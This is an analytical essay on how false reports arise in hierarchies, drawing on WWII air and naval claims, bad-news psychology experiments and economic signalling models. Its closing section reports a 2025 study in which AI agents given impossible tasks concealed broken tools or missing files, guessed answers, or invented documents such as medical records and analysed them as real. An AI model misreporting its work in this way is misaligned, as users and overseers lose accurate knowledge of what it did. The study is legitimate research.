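The naval staff knew of a loss that does not appear in its written report to the emperor. The notes of its operations chief list Atago and Maya under the 23rd, and so does the diary of his army counterpart, so the navy had told the army about both. It did tell the emperor the next morning that a third cruiser, Takao, had been torpedoed in the same place. The chief of the Naval General Staff delivered the report of the 23rd in person and may have said more than the paper contains. If he did not, the omission could have been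 deliberate or careless, and the documents do not show which. Even on the lower count, the emperor learned of all three lost battleships within a day.

The navy's reports to the emperor were fairly honest about its own ship losses, but they still gave him a false picture of the battle because the navy was badly mistaken about American losses. He could tell from the reports that the navy had lost more than twenty ships and over a hundred aircraft, when it had actually lost 28 ships and 215 aircraft. According to the same reports, the navy had sunk twenty American ships, eight of them carriers, and shot down more than 500 aircraft. The true figures were six ships and 125 aircraft. The supposed American losses made the battle look like an even fight, and Yamada suggests they may have softened the shock so much that the emperor did not think Japan had been defeated.

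### Experiments on passing on bad news

People are slow to pass on bad news even when nobody can punish them for it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports an experiment with 36 subjects. While each subject was busy with a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was absent, should call home about some good news or some bad news. After the experimenters left, an actor playing that participant arrived. All but one of the subjects told the actor that there was a message. Subjects also said whether the news was good or bad in 82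 per cent of cases when it was good, but in only 26 per cent when it was bad, even though the actor asked what else they knew about the call.

In 1972, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether people would pass on news from a phone call. Subjects met either the person the call was for or a bystander. When they met the bystander, 85 per cent said whether the news was good or bad. When they met the person concerned, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. People in an organisation could therefore discuss a problem freely among themselves without telling the person it most affects.

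*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes another experiment, in which the messenger and recipient never met. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt and counted how many came back. The finders had no reason to fear the strangers whose cards they picked up, but they still returned more of the cards with good news. This happened only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

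Psychologists disagree about whether people hesitate to give bad news because they don't want to upset the recipient or because they don't want the recipient to think badly of them. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), Dibble had participants in 165 pairs tell a friend or a stranger the result of a fake test, and timed how long they waited before speaking. They waited longer when the score was low, with no clear difference between friends and strangers. The published version, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), takes this as a sign that people were protecting their own image. But the results of *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, fit better with a private fear of upsetting the other person. Participants were about as reluctant whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email.

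Dibble also ran a version with 114 participants that added a middling score. The delay was shortest for high scores, longer for middling ones and longest for low ones. This suggests that people both held back bad news and hurried to give good news, which a comparison of only good and bad news could not have shown. The hurry to give good news is more relevant to the air base at Kanoya, where men cheered as each new sinking went up on the blackboard. People eager to announce a success can pass an unchecked claim up the chain without anyone hiding a failure.

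It is less clear how much of this applies to people whose job is to report. Head and colleagues had about 35 students play middle managers who had to pass on budget approvals and refusals to the supervisors below them. The researchers expected the managers to use memos to avoid giving bad news in person. Instead, the managers met the supervisor in person more often than they used a memo or a telephone call, especially when they had to refuse a pay rise. The researchers suggest that the managers did this because they had been told to pass the news on. But the students had no choice about whether to report, so the result shows only how they did it.

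In all of these experiments the recipient was a stranger, a friend or a subordinate, never a superior who could end the messenger's career. A general reporting to Hitler had a stronger duty to speak than a student with a telephone message, but also much more to lose. The experiments cannot show which would have affected his report more.

### Telling fear from secrecy

An officer who fears a superior's reaction tends to keep bad news from that superior, while one who is guarding a secret tends to tell only the people who need to know. The handling of Midway fits secrecy, because the army staff that had to change its plans heard within a day, while the general commanding in China had still not heard the truth a month later. In the case of the supply containers at Stalingrad, the supply officer, Jeschonnek and Göring all knew of the error, but Hitler, who was relying on the figures, did not.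 If Milch's diary is right, this is the strongest example of fear, although Göring may simply have wanted to avoid humiliation.

The delay in reporting the loss of Ozawa's carriers resembles the container story, because an officer at Toyoda's headquarters wrote about the loss in his diary before the Naval General Staff knew of it. But Toyoda reported promptly about the battleships, so fear is a doubtful explanation for the delay.

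The army's telegram of 27 October left out the surviving American carriers. It was sent down the chain of command, so its sender was not protecting himself from a superior's anger. Secrecy could explain the omission, but not the telegram's confident tone.

On 24 November 1942, Hitler had Paulus's message when he ordered the Sixth Army to stay where it was, so officers' silence does not explain that order either.

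## British and German air claims in 1940–41: a comparison

Comparing British and German air claims helps test whether authoritarian rule explains the false reports in Germany and Japan, because Britain was a parliamentary democracy and its airmen fought the Luftwaffe in the same battles. In the Battle of Britain, from 10 July to 31 October 1940, the Luftwaffe tried to defeat the Royal Air Force (RAF) so that a German army could cross the Channel. Both air forces greatly overstated how many enemy aircraft they had shot down.

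The British government published a correction in 1947, recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, as *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses*. The RAF had claimed 2,692 German aircraft destroyed, but German records showed 1,733. In the opening and closing phases, when fewer aircraft were fighting, the Germans had lost more than the RAF claimed. The RAF overclaimed in the large battles in between.

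### 15 September 1940

The historian Alfred Price has compared both sides' records for 15 September 1940, when the Luftwaffe raided London twice. Each side claimed about three times as many aircraft as it had destroyed. The British claimed 185 German aircraft and had destroyed 56, while the Germans claimed 77 British fighters and had destroyed 28.

British reporting rules were fairly strict. The air minister, Archibald Sinclair, explained them to Parliament on 21 August (Hansard, 1940). An enemy aircraft counted as certainly destroyed only if someone had seen it hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. An intelligence officer questioned the pilots when they landed, and again if he had any doubts. Communiqués left out aircraft that were only damaged or probably destroyed.

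These rules tested whether an aircraft was lost but could not show whether another pilot had already claimed it. The only bomber to fall within 20 miles of central London during the first raid was a Dornier that crashed beside Victoria Station. Nine pilots from five squadrons claimed it, and the day's total included all nine claims. Each pilot may have honestly described firing at a bomber that then went down.

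RAF intelligence officers had little time to catch duplicate claims. According to the RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2*, each squadron's intelligence officer approved his own pilots' claims, and two officers at group headquarters added up those that arrived by seven in the evening so that the BBC could broadcast the total at nine.

The more fighters attacked the same bombers, the more often this happened. Five squadrons that flew together as the "Big Wing" claimed 52 aircraft, more than a quarter of the British total. Price could confirm only five of these, plus two that the wing had shared with other units. The inflated score made the Big Wing look like a better tactic than it was, during the war and for many years afterwards.

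German pilots may have had more to gain from a false claim than British pilots did. According to Ghost Bombers, a private research site, the Luftwaffe awarded medals for claimed victories and, that summer, gave high scorers command of units. These rewards cannot explain most of the overclaiming on 15 September, when British claims were slightly more inflated than German ones.

On other days the German claims were worse. The table adds figures from Cox's *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, which also relies on postwar loss records.

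| Claims | Claimed | Destroyed | Claims per loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German, 12–19 August | 644 | 141 | 4.6 |
| German, six days between 24 August and 7 September | 366 | 115 | 3.2 |
| German, 15 September | 77 | 28 | 2.8 |
| British, 8–16 August | 501 | 283 | 1.8 |
| British, 15 September | 185 | 56 | 3.3 |
| British, 10 July–31 October | 2,692 | 1,733 | 1.6 |

### Schmid's estimate of British strength

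Joseph Schmid, the head of Luftwaffe intelligence, used the claims to estimate how many fighters Britain had left. On 16 July he reported that the RAF had about 900, of which 675 were fit to fly. The first figure was about 30 per cent too high, but the second was close to the true number of 622. He thought British factories could make 180 to 300 fighters a month and that output would fall. They made 450 to 500 a month from July to September.

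Schmid then subtracted the pilots' claims from his starting figure and allowed too little for new aircraft, as the historian Horst Boog explained in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991). By early September this method put British strength at only 150 to 300 fighters. According to Price, the British had about 800 Spitfires and Hurricanes fit to fly in mid-September.

Most of the error in Schmid's running total of RAF fighters came from the German victory claims. His low production figure would have made the total too low by 150 to 320 fighters a month, but the claims for 12 to 19 August alone subtracted about 500 fighters that the RAF had not lost. Each false claim keeps a running total too low until someone makes a fresh count.

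Schmid had reasons to slant his reports. He also worked in Göring's ministerial office, and Cox writes that he had a reputation for making his reports more palatable to Göring. He rated the Messerschmitt 110, a heavy fighter that Göring was proud of, above the British Hurricane. His department came under the operations staff, so the officers who planned the attacks had authority over the people who assessed the results. He also had the example of General Felmy, who reported serious weaknesses in the Luftwaffe soon after the war began. Göring and Jeschonnek attacked the report, and Hitler had Felmy removed. Cox calls the official reason a pretext. If he is right, Felmy was more clearly punished for an unwelcome report than anyone in the Stalingrad story. But subtracting the pilots' claims was enough to give Schmid his low figure for September, even without any wish to flatter.

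The Luftwaffe's signals intelligence service, under General Martini, had a more accurate estimate of British strength than Schmid's department, based on British radio traffic. The two organisations were rivals, and Martini did not always share what he knew. The commanders of the two air fleets in France and Belgium also disagreed about British strength. At a conference in The Hague in early September, Field Marshal Sperrle said that Fighter Command had 1,000 aircraft, while Albert Kesselring said that it had been destroyed. Göring shared Kesselring's optimism.

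On 7 September the Luftwaffe turned from the RAF's airfields to London, partly because its leaders expected to defeat the last British fighters there. Cox thinks this change ensured that Germany lost the daylight battle, because it gave the RAF time to repair its airfields and London was at the limit of the German fighters' range. Boog is less sure that it was decisive, because Fighter Command could have withdrawn to bases out of range. He also finds too few documents to say exactly how the decision was made. Hitler was angry about British raids on Berlin, and one of the Luftwaffe's air corps had always wanted to draw the British fighters into battle over London. Schmid's estimate was therefore only one reason for the attack, though it made the attack look much less risky.

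According to the RAF Museum, German crews had heard that the RAF was down to its last 50 fighters, but on 15 September more than 250 met them in each raid. Two days later Hitler postponed the invasion. The Luftwaffe's operations staff eventually realised that Fighter Command had been about twice as strong as they had thought.

### What Britain did with the wreckage

The British had physical evidence that the Germans lacked, because many German aircraft fell on English soil, including 35 of the 56 lost on 15 September. But the government was reluctant to doubt its own pilots. On 21 August, Sinclair told Parliament that their reports tended to understate German losses, although their claims for 8 to 16 August were nearly twice the real number. When an MP asked whether the public could dismiss the German figures as propaganda, Sinclair agreed, arguing that Parliament would not be meeting "in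 such happy circumstances" if the Germans had really shot down the 878 British aircraft they had claimed since 8 August. This was a sensible check on the German figures, but he didn't apply a similar one to the British figures.

By October 1940, Air Intelligence, the intelligence branch of the Air Ministry, had evidence that British claims were too high. A minute of 13 October recorded that fighter pilots and anti-aircraft gunners had claimed 2,091 German aircraft between 8 August and 2 October, while wreckage and intercepted radio messages accounted for only 837. The true figure was about 1,300, closer to the independent count than to the claims. The minute attributed the gap to shortcomings in the evidence and did not mention the possibility that the defenders had overclaimed. Cox finds no sign that anyone acted on it.

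Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command during the battle, defended the British claims in a despatch published in The London Gazette (1946). He admitted that two pilots might claim the same aircraft, but thought that damaged German aircraft that never reached home would make up for this. He called the British total "an honest approximation" and the German claims "ludicrous". In 1947, Parliament heard that the British total was 959 too high.

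The British mistake did much less harm in 1940 than Schmid's. Dowding was on the defensive, and Cox thinks he judged the Luftwaffe's strength mainly from how it attacked each day. Air Intelligence also greatly overestimated the number of German aircraft, so Dowding had no reason to think that he was close to winning or that he could safely take risks.

In 1941 the same mistake mattered more, because Fighter Command began sending large formations over occupied France. According to Vincent Orange, another speaker at the symposium, it claimed more than seven German fighters for each one it destroyed, and lost about four of its own for each German fighter destroyed. The British therefore had the worst ratio of claims to actual kills in this comparison. They could not count wrecks in enemy territory, and large formations had already produced many duplicate claims over London. Fighter Command was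 losing badly but believed it was wearing down the Luftwaffe.

### The Butt Report

Britain's night bombing had a similar problem, because at first the only evidence that a crew had bombed its target was the crew's own report. By 1941 the RAF was fitting some bombers with cameras that took a picture when the crew released its bombs. An analyst who recognised the ground in the picture could tell where the aircraft had been without relying on the crew's memory.

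Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who was Churchill's scientific adviser and did not belong to the RAF, decided to check the crews' claims against these pictures. A year earlier he had questioned Air Intelligence's estimate that German bombers could drop 4,800 tons a day on Britain, and the branch, which also had new intelligence from German codes, had cut the figure to 1,800. Now he asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant on his staff, to compare the crews' reports with 633 photographs from about 100 raids in June and July 1941. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* reports that the RAF had told the Cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets in those same months.

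Butt finished his report on 18 August. Fandom's *Butt Report* lists his main findings. Only one in three of the aircraft whose crews had reported attacking the target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. On moonless or hazy nights it was one in fifteen.

Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles. Butt's overall figure falls to about one in five if it counts every aircraft sent out, including those whose crews did not claim to have attacked. War History Online gives one in five as the figure for crews who reported success, which makes their reports look even less accurate than they were.

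People in Cologne had noticed how few bombs were falling on the city. A local expert later interviewed about some of the raids of 1941 was surprised to learn that the RAF had sent 80 or more bombers. The inhabitants had thought there were three to five, and had dismissed the larger numbers in British newspapers as propaganda.

Churchill wrote to Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that it was awful to think that "perhaps three-quarters of our bombs go astray". Portal had led Bomber Command until the previous October. He defended it by replying that the weather over Germany had been very poor in June and July, and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the command's flights.

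Neither objection justified trusting the crews' reports. Bad weather explains why aircraft missed their targets, but not why so many crews reported attacking them. A tenth of two months' flights was a large sample, over 500 flights by War History Online's count, so chance alone could hardly have made accurate crews look this inaccurate. Portal could fairly have asked whether the aircraft with cameras were typical, or whether a better summer would have given better results. But the RAF had no comparable evidence that its crews had been right.

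Bombing did not improve quickly. According to the official Canadian history of the air war, raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen in April 1942, eight months after the Butt report, had results as bad as before, and photographs rarely showed the target. By then the RAF had begun to use Gee, a radio navigation aid, and the Air Ministry had told Bomber Command to aim at the built-up areas of cities. The new policy partly adapted the target to what crews could hit, with terrible consequences for the people who lived there. Checking crews' reports against photographs also became more routine. Reports on night raids began to include both maps of the aircraft's tracks and plots of the photographs in September 1942, according to notes from the Bomber Command Museum Archives.

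### Independent measurement and its limits

The Butt Report succeeded where Martini's estimate had failed largely because Cherwell backed it. He did not depend on the RAF for his position and could take the result straight to the prime minister, who made Portal answer it. Martini worked inside the Luftwaffe and had no such ally. Air Intelligence was also more independent than Schmid's department, because it was a separate directorate and did not come under the planners. Yet it still did not question the fighter pilots' claims, even though it had the count of wrecks.

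The Butt Report is hard to treat as typical of a democracy, because Fighter Command was still accepting claims that were seven times too high in the summer when Butt checked the bomber crews' reports. Dictatorship did not rule out independent figures either. Hitler let Zeitzler bring him the daily tonnage flown into Stalingrad, although he did little with it.

The bomber crews' claims were also easier to check. One photograph could show that an aircraft had been nowhere near its target. A fighter pilot's claim over France could be checked only against wreckage the British could not reach or German records they did not have. Even so, Air Intelligence could have used its count from 1940 to estimate how much pilots usually overclaimed, and treated the claims of 1941 with more suspicion.

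## Which distortions need a motive and which do not

Knowing how much pilots usually overclaim is of limited use to a staff that does not know why. A total can be too high because pilots boasted, made honest mistakes or reported an aircraft that others had also reported. The error from each cause changes differently as the battle grows or the crews get worse. Four simple models, one from elementary probability and three from economics, help to separate these causes. In two of the models, entirely honest people still produce badly wrong reports.

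### Honest mistakes with nothing to offset them

Suppose 30 crews attack a fleet at night and sink nothing, and each crew has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a flame for a sinking ship. On average, six crews (30 × 0.2) will claim a sinking without anyone lying. The number will usually be between two and ten, and the unit will report no sinkings only about once in 800 raids. Even if each crew had only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the unit would claim at least one sinking in nearly four raids out of five.

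The true number of sinkings is zero, so crews have none to overlook and every error is an overcount. When the enemy does lose ships or aircraft, missed losses can offset false claims. This may be why the RAF claimed too few German aircraft in the quieter phases of the Battle of Britain and too many in the large battles. This pattern is also evidence against boasting as the main cause of the overclaiming, since pilots presumably wanted credit just as much in the quieter phases.

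The 20 per cent is an invented figure, but a lower error rate would have been enough to produce the claims off Formosa. On the night of 12 October, 77 aircraft carried a torpedo or a bomb, and the first reports were of ten burning ships. If each of those reports came from a different crew, 13 per cent of the attackers were mistaken. In his U.S. Naval Institute article, Fukudome attributed the exaggeration "chiefly" to the use of airmen who could not recognise ships in a night attack, which requires no motive. But boasting could produce the same totals. If a tenth of the crews honestly mistake a flame and another tenth invent a sinking, the unit still reports six.

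Double counting makes this worse by multiplying the claims for real successes. Suppose one ship sinks, and five crews see it and claim it. The other 25 crews make mistakes at the usual rate and add five false claims, so the staff receives ten claims for one ship. Nine pilots claimed the Dornier that fell beside Victoria Station, which is an almost pure case of duplication. Crews can also duplicate a false sinking when several of them mistake the same burning aircraft for a ship.

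### Why a fixed discount fails

On these assumptions, each real sinking adds four claims to the six the unit would make anyway. Five crews claim it, but on average one of them would otherwise have made a false claim. The table shows what a staff would believe if it cut the claims to a sixth, or to a third, as Fukudome did.

| Ships really sunk | Claims received | Cut to one-sixth | Cut to one-third |
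|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

A staff that checked its figures after a battle with three sinkings would find that dividing the claims by six gave the right answer. If its airmen then sank nothing but made six false claims, the same division would lead it to believe they had sunk one ship. Dividing by any other number would not bring the six claims down to zero either. A third of the eleven carriers in the announcement that History of War records is nearly four, and even a tenth is about one. A bigger failure can also look like a bigger success, because more crews make more false claims. If 60 crews attack and sink nothing, they make twelve false claims, and the staff that divides by six believes they sank two ships.

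In this example, the right correction is to subtract the six claims expected from error and divide the rest by four, which gives the true number in every row. This requires knowing how many crews attacked and how often such crews make mistakes on such a night. If the night is unusually dark and the real error rate is 30 per cent, a failed raid produces nine claims. Subtracting six and dividing by four then leaves three-quarters of a ship. Subtraction is better than a discount, but neither can replace a photograph or a search aircraft.

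Yamada writes that Imperial General Headquarters picked what it saw fit from contradictory and greatly inflated reports. Picking among reports has much the same weakness as discounting them, because a staff that rejects the four least convincing of six false claims still accepts two false ones.

### What gets lost between levels

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that the growth of firms is limited because information and instructions deteriorate each time someone passes them on. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and he thought that reports going up suffered similar losses. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote his argument at length and extend it in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015).

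If nine-tenths of a report's content survives each of five levels, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) reaches the top. The losses multiply because people can garble only what is still intact. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn use this point against the economists Marris and Mueller, who argued that errors grow in a straight line. That would leave half the content after five steps and nothing after ten, whereas multiplication leaves 35 per cent after ten.

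Williamson held that these losses would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and that conflicting objectives would add to them. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell passages along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. The people retelling the passages could still be satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details. In a version with drawings, eighteen people each copied the previous person's picture, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

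Removing levels does not always help, because each superior then has more people to listen to. Suppose 90 per cent of a report survives each step. With ten subordinates per superior, a hundred workers are two steps from the top, and 81 per cent of a report survives. With five subordinates per superior, they are three steps away, and 73 per cent survives. But a superior with five subordinates can question each of them more carefully. If this raises the surviving share to 95 per cent at each step, 86 per cent of the report reaches the top through the longer chain, compared with 81 per cent through the shorter one.

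The model fits Formosa only in part, because it describes content that fades, and the claims off Formosa grew. Kuno's figures also passed through the Combined Fleet unchanged. Bartlett's subjects worked from memory, whereas a staff officer can copy a message word for word.

The information that disappeared was mostly about uncertainty, such as "type unknown" or "damaged". If each step preserves the number of ships but drops the words "type unknown" one time in three, only 13 per cent of reports would still include those words after five steps. Damaged ships could also gradually become sunken ones in the reports. If a unit reports ten damaged ships, and three staffs in turn each decide that a fifth of those still listed as damaged have probably sunk, the final report has about five sinkings. Each staff's judgement might be reasonable on its own, but no staff had new evidence.

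The warnings about the Stalingrad airlift kept their main content on the way to Hitler, but coming through Zeitzler they lost the airmen's authority.

Williamson started from a remark by another economist, Kenneth Boulding, that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation was, the more likely its leaders were to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Williamson's formula covers only size. With the same number of levels and the same loss at each, a democracy's chain of command would do no better than a dictatorship's. Fear would matter in this model only if it reduced the share that survived each step.

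Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and argue, from a computer simulation, that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, in the sense that its leaders no longer have the information they need to find out what is wrong. That may be too pessimistic for organisations that can measure their results from outside the chain of command, as Cherwell did with the bombing photographs.

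### Shading a report for a wary superior

The next model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), starts with a conflict of interest between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The receiver's action affects them both. The sender loses nothing by sending a message, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true.

Suppose a field commander knows the enemy's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. Before he reports, his superior considers every value equally likely. The superior wants to send reinforcements that match the enemy's strength exactly. The commander always wants 0.1 more, perhaps because he cares more about his own sector than about the rest of the front. Each man's loss is the square of the difference between the reinforcements sent and the amount he wanted. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and the 0.1 is the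 commander's bias.

If the superior believed every exact figure, a commander who faced an enemy strength of 0.3 would report 0.4. A superior who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the commander would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that a sender in the commander's position can credibly report only a range that contains the true figure.

With a bias of 0.1, at most two ranges are possible, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above it. The superior sends 0.15, the middle of the lower range, when he hears "weak", and 0.65, the middle of the upper range, when he hears "strong". A commander who faces exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either amount, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 0.3 he prefers the smaller force and above 0.3 the larger one, so he reports honestly in both ranges. If the boundary were anywhere else, he would sometimes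 gain by using the wrong word.

In general, a bias of b puts the boundary between two messages at 0.5 − 2b. When the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary is at zero. The commander then wants to say "strong" whatever he faces, so the superior learns nothing from the word. A third message becomes possible only when the bias is below about 0.083. The ranges also get wider in the direction of the bias. In the example, "strong" covers 0.7 of the scale and "weak" only 0.3, so the report that gets the commander more troops is less precise.

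The superior in this model is never fooled. He sends 0.5 on average, which is also the enemy's average strength, so over many reports the commander gets no more troops than he would have got by telling the exact truth. Both men are worse off because the messages are vague. In October 1944, by contrast, the high command in Tokyo wrongly believed that ten or eleven carriers had been sunk.

The model assumes that the receiver understands how the sender produces his messages, and that assumption fails there. Tokyo mistook the Combined Fleet's repetition of Kuno's figures for a review of them, and Fukudome's discount was far too small. If the superior in the example believed that his commander had no bias, he would accept each inflated figure and send 0.1 too much almost every time. Vice Admiral Shima, who saw through the claims and turned back, was closer to the receiver in the model.

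The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, but the crews off Formosa mostly did not. Their ignorance is a separate problem. A receiver who understood how often such crews were wrong could still have interpreted their reports correctly.

Laboratory experiments support the basic idea but suggest that people are more honest than the theory predicts. According to *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), senders passed on less information when their interests differed more from the receiver's, and average payoffs came close to the theoretical ones. But the messages revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts for purely self-interested senders. In many organisations, making a false statement is also risky, because someone may discover it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to the model a second kind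 of message, in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff.

The model may explain Hitler's treatment of true warnings better than it explains his belief in false promises. A general who said the Sixth Army could not hold out usually wanted permission to withdraw. If Hitler thought this wish was strong enough, he could dismiss the general's figures, as the model's superior dismisses a commander with a bias of 0.25. He called such officers defeatists, which was roughly an accusation of bias. But he did not suspect Göring in the same way, although Göring had a reputation to protect. He also ignored Jeschonnek's retraction, although it embarrassed Jeschonnek, who had no obvious reason to invent it.

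### Rewards for agreeing with the superior

A subordinate may also adjust his report because his superior judges him by whether they agree. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this can happen even when the superior wants the truth. In the model, which the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains in plain terms, a superior needs an estimate of some quantity. He has a rough estimate of his own, and a subordinate can produce a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the superior can judge the subordinate's work only by comparing the two estimates. The subordinate then has a reason to find out what his superior thinks and move his own estimate towards it.

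Suppose a superior guesses that an air fleet can deliver 400 tons a day, while a staff officer who has studied the question thinks it can deliver 100. The superior knows that the officer's methods are better, so he gives the officer's figure twice the weight of his own. If the officer reports 100, the superior arrives at 200 tons (100 + 100 + 400, divided by three). If the officer has heard about the guess and reports 250 to be safe, the superior arrives at 300. If he reports 400, the superior stays at 400 and thinks his guess has been independently confirmed, when in effect he has counted it twice. A shrewder superior would suspect this, but he could not tell how much of a report of 250 came from study and how much from the officer's knowledge of the guess.

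In Prendergast's model, the superior creates this problem by tying rewards to performance so that the subordinate will work hard. If he doesn't tie them, the subordinate stays honest but has less reason to make an effort. Prendergast also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised.

Overcoming Bias points out that a superior in this model should hide his opinion until the subordinate has reported, but real superiors with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they may want to show dominance, or may have superiors who will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Hitler had no superior, but he had publicly committed himself to holding Stalingrad, and advisers who agreed with him helped him keep to that commitment. This would explain his behaviour without assuming that he wanted a better estimate.

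Keitel's behaviour fits the model most easily. Hayward calls him sycophantic and quotes him repeatedly telling Hitler, "The Volga must be held!" Keitel was telling Hitler what Hitler already believed, without adding any information. He had no detailed figures about the airlift, so he was not suppressing a better estimate of his own.

Jeschonnek's case is more difficult. According to HistoryNet, his assurance on 20 November confirmed Hitler's existing decision to keep the army in place. Jeschonnek could probably tell from Hitler's description of the situation which answer was welcome. But he also believed that the encirclement would be short. Hayward notes that Hitler always wanted immediate answers, and thinks Jeschonnek should have asked for a little time before giving one. He could have reached the same estimate through a hurried comparison with Demyansk, without any wish to please. His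 retraction fits the model badly, because he contradicted Hitler when Hitler's preference was even clearer than before.

Göring is a better example than Jeschonnek. He later told Richthofen that he had played the optimist at the very beginning and supported Hitler's decision to stand fast, though he still thought then that the encirclement was temporary.

Stalingrad did not meet one condition of the model, that the truth stays hidden. The daily tonnage showed the airlift's true capacity, so Hitler could have judged his advisers by it within a week. He also promoted Richthofen and Weichs, which suggests that he rewarded more than agreement.

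### The causes of each episode

In the table below, "fits" means that the model matches what people did and explains much of the error. "Partly" means that it explains less of the error or that the evidence is weak. Shading requires a conflict of interest, which can come from fear, ambition or rivalry. Agreeing to gain a reward requires ambition or fear, and rivalry between services would not produce it.

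Honest error is the only model that fits cases from all three countries. The two models that need a motive best fit the men around Hitler and Schmid, whose superior was Göring. None of the four models explains the false figure for Midway that reached General Hata, because the people who issued it knew the correct figure and were protecting a secret or morale.

| Episode | Honest error | Loss between levels | Shading | Agreement with a superior |
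|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the model need fear, ambition or rivalry?** | **No** | **No** | **Yes, any of them** | **Yes, fear or ambition** |
| Crews' claims off Formosa | Fits | – | Partly | – |
| Kuno's total of carriers sunk | Fits | Partly | Partly | – |
| Tokyo's belief in that total | Fits | Partly | – | – |
| Army telegram of 27 October 1944 | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Carrier losses as Hata heard them | – | – | – | – |
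| Jeschonnek's first estimate | Fits | – | – | Partly |
| Göring's promise and his silence about the containers | – | – | Partly | Fits |
| Advice from Keitel and Jodl | – | – | – | Fits |
| Hitler's dismissal of the warnings | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Schmid's estimate of British fighters | Fits | – | – | Partly |
| RAF fighter claims, 1940–41 | Fits | – | – | – |
| British bomber crews' reports, 1941 | Fits | – | – | – |

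## AI agents that report success they have not had

The usual human motives do not easily explain an AI agent's false reports, because the agent has no career to protect and no rival service to outdo. In the simplest case, one person asks one agent for a refund or a summary of a document, and the agent finishes with a message about what it has done. This message is an upward report, and it is the only part of the agent's work that many people read.

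An agent reports false success when it says a task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the airline's database contains no refund. Such a claim is far easier to check than the number of American carriers was in 1944, because anyone with access can look in the database.

### Broken tools and missing files

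*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents hide failures from users as people hide them from their bosses. The researchers ran eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They made every task impossible to do as asked, by disabling a tool or leaving out necessary information, so an honest agent only had to say what had gone wrong. The instructions did not encourage lying, and the researchers removed any wording that put explicit pressure on the agent.

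| Fault | What counted as a false report | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool for reading files does not work | Answering without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the information | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| File unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
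| No tool for downloading a document | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| Document to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

Some agents guessed. Others took numbers from a similarly named file and presented them as if they came from the one marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL". In the download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it. The invented documents included medical records. Agents invented and analysed documents without disclosing it in 22 per cent of the tasks with no download tool and 45 per cent of those where the document did not exist.

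Guo and colleagues judged the agents leniently, counting an agent as honest if its reply, or the invented file itself, gave any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but it labelled them, so it scored zero when the document did not exist. OpenAI, its developer, had trained it specifically against deception, and the training worked in that situation. In a very similar one, where the download tool was missing, GPT-5 kept quiet about the failure in 72.5 per cent of tasks.

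The wording of the task also affected the results. For three of the models that misreported most often, the researchers dropped the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a single letter. False reports fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 for GLM-4.5. An agent that may reply only with a letter cannot say that the file would not open, so some of what the study calls deception was compliance with a badly designed answer format, although it still misled the user.

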